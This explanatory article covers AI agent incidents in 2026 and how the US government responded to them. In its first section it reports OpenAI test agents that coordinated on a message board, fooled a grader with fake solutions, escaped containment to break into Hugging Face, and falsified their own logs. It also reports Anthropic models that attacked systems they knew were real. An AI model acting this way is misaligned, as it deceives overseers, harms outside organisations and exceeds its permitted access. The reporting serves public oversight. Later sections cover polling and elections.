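# Frontier AI and the gap between concern and government action: executive meetings and Senate hearings on AI agent attacks

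## What are AI agent attacks, and what can a government do about them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the companies that build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. Most people first used these models as chatbots, which answer one question at a time. An AI agent is the same kind of model, but it takes many steps by itself to reach a goal. A person sets the goal and gives the model software tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model then chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, and it can continue for hours or days without anyone approving the steps.

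In an AI agent attack, AI agents do most of the work of gaining unauthorised access to a computer system. Sometimes a person intends the attack. In November 2025, for example, news broke that a China-linked group had used Anthropic's AI in a hacking campaign. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst wrote to the national cyber director to ask, among other things, whether the White House knew of similar cases. At other times, agents break into an outsider's system without anyone intending it, while pursuing a task their developer gave them.

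Unintended attacks of this kind prompted a series of political responses in Washington in the second half of 2026. Officials met privately with AI executives, a Senate subcommittee held a public hearing, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Lawmakers also proposed binding rules, which are legal requirements that an authority or court can enforce. People disagree about why concern led more readily to some of these responses than to others.

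Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan anticipated part of the problem in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which argued that existing incident reporting was not good enough to explain harm by agents. To work out why an agent acted as it did, an investigator needs structured records held by the companies, such as the instructions a user gave.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. In mid-July 2026 it announced that an AI agent system had broken into its infrastructure, but it could not tell which model the system used. The intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

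OpenAI had been measuring how good its models were at hacking. To find the upper limit, it ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, in a test environment designed without a direct route to the open internet. The figures politicians usually repeat come from Chris Painter, president of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Painter testified at the Senate hearing on 30 September, and *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported his figures. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*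 (2026) gives the same numbers for the board and the attack but says "tens of thousands" of agents were launched, so the 10,000 figure is best treated as rough.

Nobody had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. A mistake in the test gave some agents impossible tasks, and METR found that these were usually the agents that began looking for ways to cheat. They found traces of other agents working in parallel. One set up a message board, and more than 50 joined within a few hours. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Much of the effort went into getting the automated grader to accept fake solutions. The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of that project.

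OpenAI first said the models were looking for the answers to the test. METR, working from about 1,300 transcripts, concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. Agents joined in even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some also worked on falsifying the record of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Much of this was aimed at a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place.

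OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. An internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. On 4 July, agents that had gained administrator privileges inside the company caused a service outage. According to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, OpenAI revoked the privileges, patched the system and continued training, but the agents had a new message board days later.

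The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, while OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by the think tank IAPS. IAPS considers the attack the first known case in which an AI system, acting outside its developer's intentions, picked a target by itself and attacked it from start to finish.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model that did most of the work in the incident was an internal research prototype the company never planned to release. This matters for law because many proposals for governing AI impose duties at release, such as pre-deployment testing, which means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public gets it. Such rules could miss a model that does damage while still inside the laboratory. The Next Web raised the same doubt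 about Europe's reporting rules.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from METR's investigation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period under study and could redact non-public information. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. There was so much material that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that a brief review of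 specific questions is not a root-cause investigation, which METR had also made explicit.

The figures fit what OpenAI and Hugging Face have published, and none of this is a reason to distrust them. But the evidence exists because OpenAI chose to give outsiders access.

### Anthropic's disclosure and OpenAI's growing list

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July and published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model had ended up inside the real systems of an outside organisation. Anthropic grouped the six runs into three incidents affecting three organisations, the earliest in April. It sent notices to the organisations on 27 July. Two of them had noticed nothing until then, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

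The cause differed from OpenAI's case. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. The models did not have to break out of anything to find real targets while looking for a practice one. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. That is a fair description of the open connection, but it fits some of the models' behaviour in the transcripts less well. One model, Opus 4.7, identified a target as real and carried on. Another, Mythos 5, noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself again that everything around it was staged. Harmful code that it put online ran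 on 15 real systems in about an hour. A third, newer model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

At the start of September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki forum, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). The agents had used the site to share test answers and ways around restrictions. Investigators later found similar messages on other websites, including a high school chemistry wiki, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said the wiki activity was separate from the July breach.

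On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Another four followed in mid-October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the four "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. The company had now published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, by the count in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

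The figure of 19 counts disclosures, and it is hard to say how it relates to the number of incidents. A company that searches its logs carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Some of the 19 are also cases of agents misbehaving inside OpenAI rather than attacking outside systems. METR had separately documented 44 cases in which leading AI companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. So the July breach was unusual more for its scale than for the type of behavior involved.

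### What a government can do

Governments can respond in several ways when a company's product has done harm. The table lists the options in the United States, from mildest to strongest.

| Form of response | Who can use it | Legal effect on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | Any official, from a member of Congress to the president | None |
| Letter | Any member of Congress, alone or with others | None; the deadline in it is a request |
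| Hearing | A congressional committee or subcommittee, usually at its chair's decision | An invited witness may decline; a witness who knowingly lies can face prosecution |
| Subpoena | A committee, under its own rules; some agencies and the courts | A legal duty to testify or hand over documents |
| Voluntary accord | The White House or an agency, if companies agree | No penalty of its own for breaking the promise |
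| Executive order | The president | Binds federal agencies; reaches companies only through powers that existing law grants |
| Statute | Congress and the president; state legislatures for their own states | A binding rule |
| Enforcement | Prosecutors, regulators and state attorneys general, through the courts | Fines, court orders or criminal penalties |

The order is imperfect because a subpoena has more legal force than a voluntary accord, since defying one can bring a charge of contempt of Congress. The accord still comes further down because it concerns how a company builds and tests its models, while a subpoena only obtains information.

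On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) published the letter to OpenAI, in which the members asked the company to release its logs of the incident and answer a list of questions by 24 August. In September, senators of both parties sent OpenAI separate queries (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, 2026). A letter takes little effort, and any member can send one. But members of the minority party control no committee, so they can do little if a company misses their deadline.

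The majority decides what committees do, so Casar, Ramirez and colleagues had to write to the Speaker of the House to ask for hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. Witnesses can decline an invitation to testify, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did for the Senate hearing in September, according to its chairman. To compel a witness to appear, a committee needs a subpoena. To punish someone who defies it, the committee generally needs the Justice Department to bring a case, although the Senate can also ask a court to order compliance.

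The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September, is a voluntary accord. Its public promises carry no legal penalty of their own, but they can still put some indirect pressure on the companies. Federal and state law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that advertises a safety measure and then drops it might face a legal claim. Journalists, investors and rivals can also compare a company's conduct with what it signed. How well either kind of pressure works depends on whether outsiders can see a breach.

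The president can issue an executive order in a day and without Congress, but the order is directed at the government's own agencies. If an agency already has power over companies, such as control of exports, the president can direct how it uses that power. The president cannot create a new offence or licence without a basis in existing law, and a successor can revoke the order.

A statute can do both, and bills appeared within two days of OpenAI's announcement. On 23 July, while the White House said it was monitoring the matter, members of the House put forward an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. A bipartisan group of six proposed mandatory security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. A news report republished by Representative Lieu's office describes both proposals. A bill does not bind companies until it has passed both chambers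 and either the president has signed it or Congress has overridden a veto.

A government does not need a new statute to begin enforcement, because breaking into computers is already illegal. Representative Lieu's office published an article arguing that a human who had done what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. But Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that criminal statutes traditionally require proof of human intent, as Liu reported. The evidence in the Hugging Face case suggests that no person at OpenAI intended the break-in. Civil law looks more promising. Ohm pointed to negligence and product liability, but warned that the courts would take time to sort out confusing case law. On 29 September a non-governmental group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction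 against further unauthorised access by its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### Four tests of oversight

Oversight should mean checking by public officials that produces information, can compel answers, has consequences and is followed up. Contact alone is not enough, because a company can attend every meeting, answer every letter and send a witness to every hearing without changing what it does. Each response in the table can be judged against the four parts of this definition.

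One test of a meeting or hearing is whether officials learned something the company would not have told them otherwise. Painter told the subcommittee in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed from AI systems. A senator who hears in private what OpenAI has already posted on its website has not gained any. The test is hard to apply because it depends on what a company would have done if nobody had asked. On 9 September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter demanding a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. A week later OpenAI disclosed six. The senator or Reuters may have prompted the disclosure, or OpenAI may already have been preparing it. The German wiki incident is clearer because reporters revealed it. So is a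 June breach of an Australian Medicare data portal, which the Australian government did not hear about until September.

The usual comparison for an investigator that can compel answers is the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes and has subpoena powers. Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, want a similar body for serious AI incidents. They note that, as far as anyone knows, the only people to examine the Hugging Face breach did so with OpenAI's consent. That consent got METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had complained of. But METR also admits that, while drafting, it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This experience is an argument for voluntary access, since people may talk more freely to invited investigators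 than to inspectors, but it is at least as good an argument for compulsion, since inspectors with legal powers would not need to worry about being invited again.

For the purposes of oversight, failure carries a consequence only if somebody else can impose it, such as a fine, a court order, a withdrawn contract or a charge of contempt. Failure here includes a refusal to answer as well as the original lapse in safety. After the summer, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models closest to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to TechSpot. But OpenAI imposed these measures on itself and could lift them when it liked, so they were not consequences in this sense.

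Of the four questions, whether anyone checked afterwards is probably the easiest to neglect, because attention has usually moved on by the time there is something to check. After the July breach, OpenAI promised tighter controls on its test environments and better monitoring of its agents. METR's August investigators did not assess those plans, which fell outside the terms OpenAI had agreed with them. An official who wanted to know whether the promised controls were in place and working would have had to go back and ask.

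## How worried are voters and politicians, and does the worry decide votes?

Polls from 2026 show that most Americans worry about AI and want rules for it, but far fewer treat it as a reason to choose one candidate over another. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how much an issue affects a voter's choices, as distinct from the voter's opinion on it.

### How worried people are

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said "too quickly". The margin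 of error was 2.9 percentage points.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. Even in a month when rogue agents filled the news, 52 per cent worried more about humans using AI to do harm, against 33 per cent who worried more about autonomous agents.

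Most of this worry predates the summer's incidents. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited, more concerned, or both equally. In June 2025, 50 per cent were more concerned than excited. In June 2026, weeks before the breach, the figure was 52 per cent of 3,488 adults, a change too small to mean much. In February, Pew had also found that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), and AP-NORC found about the same share in September. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their own lives, a share that had hardly changed since March.

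### Support for rules, and what the questions leave out

Support for regulation is broader still. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91 per cent said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 per cent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025, while 12 per cent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74 per cent), Republicans (61 per cent) and independents (56 per cent) wanted more.

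Wording probably accounts for much of the 20-point gap between 86 and 66 per cent. The phrase "independent safety standards" is attractive but leaves out who would write or enforce them. When Navigator asked respondents to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 per cent included independent experts from outside government and the industry, but only 33 per cent included a new federal agency. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 67 per cent did not trust the government to regulate AI, The Next Web reported. A binding rule needs somebody to enforce it, and some of the 86 per cent would presumably withdraw their support if the question named an agency.

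Unlike many pollsters, Quinnipiac mentioned a drawback in its question, which was slower AI development. But a slowdown is a drawback only to people who like the current pace, and AP-NORC's figures suggest that most Americans would welcome one. A harder test would include a consequence that respondents dislike, such as more expensive products or a Chinese lead in AI.

AP-NORC came closer to that by asking how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said so of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most said the same of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. People rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them, but the order is still informative.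 Only about half gave promoting innovation that rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, which is the reason politicians most often give for leaving AI companies alone. A majority would probably still support rules if a question made them choose between goals, but these polls don't show how large that majority would be.

### Worry among politicians

In mid-September, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", and he told the United Nations that the United States rejected global regulation of AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson asked the companies to "self-regulate" and later described the fears as a Chinese psychological operation, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). In *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, Gold (2026) predicted that the chief executives visiting Washington that week were more likely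 to be celebrated than reprimanded. AP-NORC found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

Below the leadership, politicians were less divided by party. Senators from both parties had voiced alarm, and 23 states had urged Congress to regulate. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) drew on a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1, an AI sceptic, to 5, an AI booster. The party averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed widely only on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

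Voters who care about AI safety can't send a clear message by choosing one party over the other if both hold much the same range of views. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey published in July, 51 per cent agreed with neither party on AI policy.

### From opinion to votes

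AI falls far down the list when people have to choose among issues. Navigator asked Americans which five issues the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7 per cent included AI. The share was 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October, the fastest growth of any issue Navigator tested in 2026, even though worry about AI barely moved over the summer. By October AI was level with crime and taxes, but still well behind inflation and the cost of living (61 per cent), jobs and the economy (44 per cent) and healthcare (41 per cent).

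Other pollsters found the same issues on top. In a Pew survey, 84 per cent of registered voters said the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's list (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

To use invented numbers, suppose a legislator's district has 1,000 voters, and 750 of them favour binding rules for AI developers. Only 30 of those 750 would change their vote over the issue. The other 720 supporters will vote based on prices or party.

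Suppose also that half of the 30 already plan to vote for her. If she champions a bill, she can gain at most 15 votes. If opponents respond by running advertisements against her, perhaps about another issue, and she loses 20 votes as a result, she ends up at least five votes worse off for doing what three-quarters of her district wanted. If she wants to be re-elected, it is then rational to ignore the 750, even if she agrees with them.

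If the number of people who vote on the issue rises from 30 to 60, and half are again already on her side, she gains 30 votes and loses 20. Under these assumptions, she breaks even at 40 such voters. This shift doesn't require anyone in the district to change their opinion of AI. In a close race, she might also pursue 15 votes that she would otherwise ignore. If her opponent supports the same bill, there may be no votes to gain.

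For *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staffers which three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Ninety-three per cent chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6 per cent chose AI or data centres. But the survey dates from the spring, before the agent attacks and most of the campaign.

### How often policy matches what the majority wants

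In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, political scientists at Columbia University, examined whether each of the 50 states had the policies that most of its residents wanted. They covered 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, healthcare, education and law enforcement. National polls usually include too few people from small states to measure opinion there directly, so they used the polls to model how opinion varied by demographic group and by state, then weighted the groups by their share of each state's population.

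State policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, no more often than a coin toss would. The more people in a state supported a policy, the more likely the state was to have it, but a bare majority was often not enough. Matches were more common on salient issues. Salience was among the largest influences found, along with term limits and how professional a legislature was, which roughly means how much time, pay and staff its members had.

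The study fits the invented district well, but it has two limitations. It is observational, so something else about prominent issues might explain why policy matches public opinion better on them. Lax and Phillips also measured salience by press coverage, not by how much an issue affects people's votes. AI agent attacks were salient by that measure in September 2026, but they may not have mattered much to how people voted.

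### What happened in November

The midterm elections on 3 November tested whether worry about AI decides votes, though mostly on the issue of data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quoted CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict building. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, also counted 41, and voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one.

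Lundry (2026) counted 47 measures in *Data Center Doldrums*. The higher figure may come from a broader definition, because Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), also includes deals with developers and voter-approval requirements written to stop a data centre. The side favouring restriction won 46 of the 47 measures and 73 per cent of the roughly 260,000 votes. It lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

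The city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but in November about 80 per cent of voters still voted to overturn each rezoning.

These landslides are good evidence of what voters think about data centres, but weaker evidence of how much they care. Unlike an election between candidates, a ballot measure separates one issue from all the others. Someone who has come to the polls to vote for a senator can also vote against data centres without caring much about them. The people who gathered signatures in Wilmington clearly cared, but there may not have been many of them.

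Poll results on whether the issue decided votes for candidates depended heavily on how pollsters asked. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In July, Pew Research Center had asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss (*Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms*, 2026). The table compares the Pew result with four others.

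| What the pollster asked for | Result for AI or data centres | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crucial or major factor in the vote for Congress | AI and data centres: 56% | Government corruption 90%, cost of living 89% | NBC exit poll, in Lundry |
| A "crucial" factor | AI data centres: about 25% | Well below corruption and the cost of living | AP Voter Poll, in Lundry |
| Five priorities for the president and Congress | AI: 21% | Inflation and cost of living 61% | Navigator Research |
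| One issue for candidates to discuss, in the voter's own words | AI: under 4% | Economic issues 29% | Pew Research Center |
| The most important issue in one's own vote | Data centres: 3% | 14th of 15 issues | TrueDot.ai poll, in Lundry |

The polls differ in date and respondents, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the share is highest where people could call any number of issues important and lowest where they had to choose one.

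Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) stressed that a majority had told exit pollsters data centres were a top issue for them. An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot.ai suggests that such figures may overstate the issue's influence. In late October it surveyed 1,952 registered voters and split them at random into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions influenced them at all, and followed up only with those who said yes. In that half, 33 per cent said data centres had influenced their vote. Lundry says many people will give an issue some credit unless they first have the chance to say it didn't matter.

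OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in data centres looking unimportant. But the random split makes the effect of the wording hard to dismiss. Even a small part of that third of voters could have decided a close race if they really switched sides.

Results for individual politicians are hard to interpret. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats were rated as AI boosters on a scorecard. But the scorecard rates Republicans in general as favourable to data centres, and voters were turning against the party for many other reasons. The figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats in similar races. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).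 In Ohio's Senate race, CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed a local data centre voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, but Democrats were also more likely to oppose one.

In the CBS exit poll, by Lundry's account, 62 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that Republicans still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Like the 720 voters in the invented district, they held the opinion but voted on something else.

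The low-salience explanation is only partly right for data centres. Data centres ranked well below prices and corruption, but they gave candidates a reason to campaign and possibly moved some votes. The explanation looks stronger for AI agents, though the evidence is indirect. No question in the table covered agents or safety rules, and NBC combined AI and data centres in one item, so its 56 per cent figure does not show which one voters had in mind.

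### Why data centres became a voting issue and agents did not

In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters' opposition to data centres rose with proximity, from 40 per cent for the country as a whole to 52 per cent for New Jersey and 65 per cent for the voter's own town, according to Lundry. The July breach of Hugging Face's servers had no similar local presence, and most Americans could learn of it only from the news.

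People also expect data centres to cost them money. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, higher electricity bills came first at 23 per cent. Harm from AI itself tied for second at 15 per cent, so the votes against data centres did include some worry about the technology. Lundry thinks the election was about affordability and that data centres were the part of it voters could see. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) likewise traced the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. An agent attack on a company's servers does not visibly raise household bills.

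The issue grew quickly once people made that connection. In September 2025, a poll found that 44 per cent of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby. After that November's elections, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll could yet show whether voters had data centres in mind. By May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed one in their own community, according to a Gallup survey cited by Newsweek. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes candidates of both parties running advertisements against data centres by August. Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". It's hard to imagine an equally simple attack over pre-deployment testing, particularly when the parties' average positions on AI safety were so close.

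Local government also gave opponents something to vote on. A council can refuse to rezone a field, and in many places residents can overrule the council. But a town can do little about how OpenAI isolates its test environments. Officials in Washington or a state capital could do more, but voters can reach them only through elections in which AI is one of many issues.

Voters in local measures seem more willing to reject a data centre than to approve a procedure. This may be a further problem for anyone hoping to turn worry about AI agents into votes, because most proposals for governing agents are procedures, such as audits and incident reports. In Lundry's count, advisory questions on whether to allow data centres averaged 81 per cent for the restrictive side, and votes on specific projects averaged 79. The five measures that only set up a procedure, without mentioning data centres, averaged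 51 per cent, or 57 without Harwood. Five measures is a small sample, and these towns may have differed in other ways.

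## What did private meetings between officials and AI executives produce?

Because so few votes depended on AI agents, officials had a lot of freedom in responding to the summer's attacks. Several began by talking to the companies in private. The Senate had tried something similar three years earlier.

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened the first of nine "AI Insight Forums", which he ran with one other Democrat and two Republicans. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates sat with union leaders, researchers and civil rights advocates in front of more than 60 senators. Reporters had to wait outside, and senators could submit questions only in writing. Schumer argued that people would speak more frankly without cameras. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, objected to letting technology executives address senators in private without facing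 hard questions.

Schumer said afterwards that he had asked whether government needed a role in regulating AI, and that everyone had raised a hand. That agreement was too general to turn into a bill. In a "roadmap" published in May 2024, the four senators proposed at least $32 billion a year of federal spending on non-military AI and left the drafting of rules to the Senate's committees. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a law on the safety of frontier AI. Schumer's office published the forum participants' written statements, but the talks of July and August 2026 left much less of a written record.

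### Altman's talks with senators in July

On 27 July, six days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner confirmed that the senator would host the chief executives of OpenAI and Nvidia, Altman and Jensen Huang, that week. Warner is the most senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI. The spokesperson would not give the agenda, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*.

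Altman met two other senators on 29 July, the Democrat Raphael Warnock and the Republican Bernie Moreno, and was still expected to see Warner. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*, reported that Altman told reporters he had come to discuss OpenAI's upcoming models, and that the hack had come up "a little bit" but was not the focus. He added that OpenAI was holding many other meetings about the hack. He also visited the White House that week.

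The talks produced no announced agreement, and the public learned little beyond who attended, the date and Altman's few remarks. It is hard to say what the senators could have learned, because METR had not yet corrected OpenAI's first account of why the agents had attacked. People outside the room also cannot tell whether Altman already knew about the June breach of the Australian Medicare portal or mentioned it.

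### The August meeting on testing

The next meeting was planned for 4 August. Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026), published that morning, reported that staff from the four companies would meet the president's advisers to discuss voluntary safety testing. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the meeting would focus on the government's efforts to measure how good the most advanced American models were at hacking.

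The testing programme came from an executive order Trump signed in June, which encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). On 3 August, the day before the meeting, the White House announced that it had settled how the tests would work, but left open whether the public would ever see the details. So the companies' staff had probably come to hear the plan or settle practical questions, more than to negotiate the design.

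It makes sense to keep some details of the tests secret. A developer that knows the exact tasks in a hacking test can train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed list of what a model can break into would help criminals. But if the White House publishes nothing, outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are any good. It could at least say which models the government has tested and whether it asked for changes, neither of which would help a criminal much.

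The programme also fits the July breach poorly, because a test timed to a release date would not have reached OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

### The lunch of 29 September

Trump also had a private dinner with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Their relationship needed some repair. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman" and the industry's most prominent advocate of slower development. A dinner can help two people work together, and Amodei did sign the president's accord, but he may have had other reasons. A private dinner also gives outsiders no commitment they can check.

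The lunch at the White House on 29 September was larger and, by the end, much less private. Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, hosted Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman gave the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day. The stated aim of the lunch was to address Americans' fears about AI, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

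After the meal, Trump led the executives out to the White House driveway and took questions for about half an hour while they stood behind him (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). He announced the Joint Commitment there and compared it to a constitution. He said the executives had also agreed to make data centres more welcome by giving money to local schools or reducing energy costs. The midterms were five weeks away, and data centres were the AI issue that was influencing voters.

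Reporters heard about the agreement before they saw its text. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that when they asked the White House for details, it told them to turn on notifications for the president's social media account. Trump posted the text late that evening.

### What the Joint Commitment contains

The document Trump posted is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It has one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump signed it along with Amodei (Anthropic), Brockman (OpenAI), Huang (Nvidia), Musk (xAI), Pichai (Google) and Zuckerberg (Meta). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

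Companies that train and deploy frontier models are supposed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out as follows:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during both training and deployment. This includes risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats. The company should also ensure that its models do not break into or use technical systems in ways nobody intended.
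2. A separate internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
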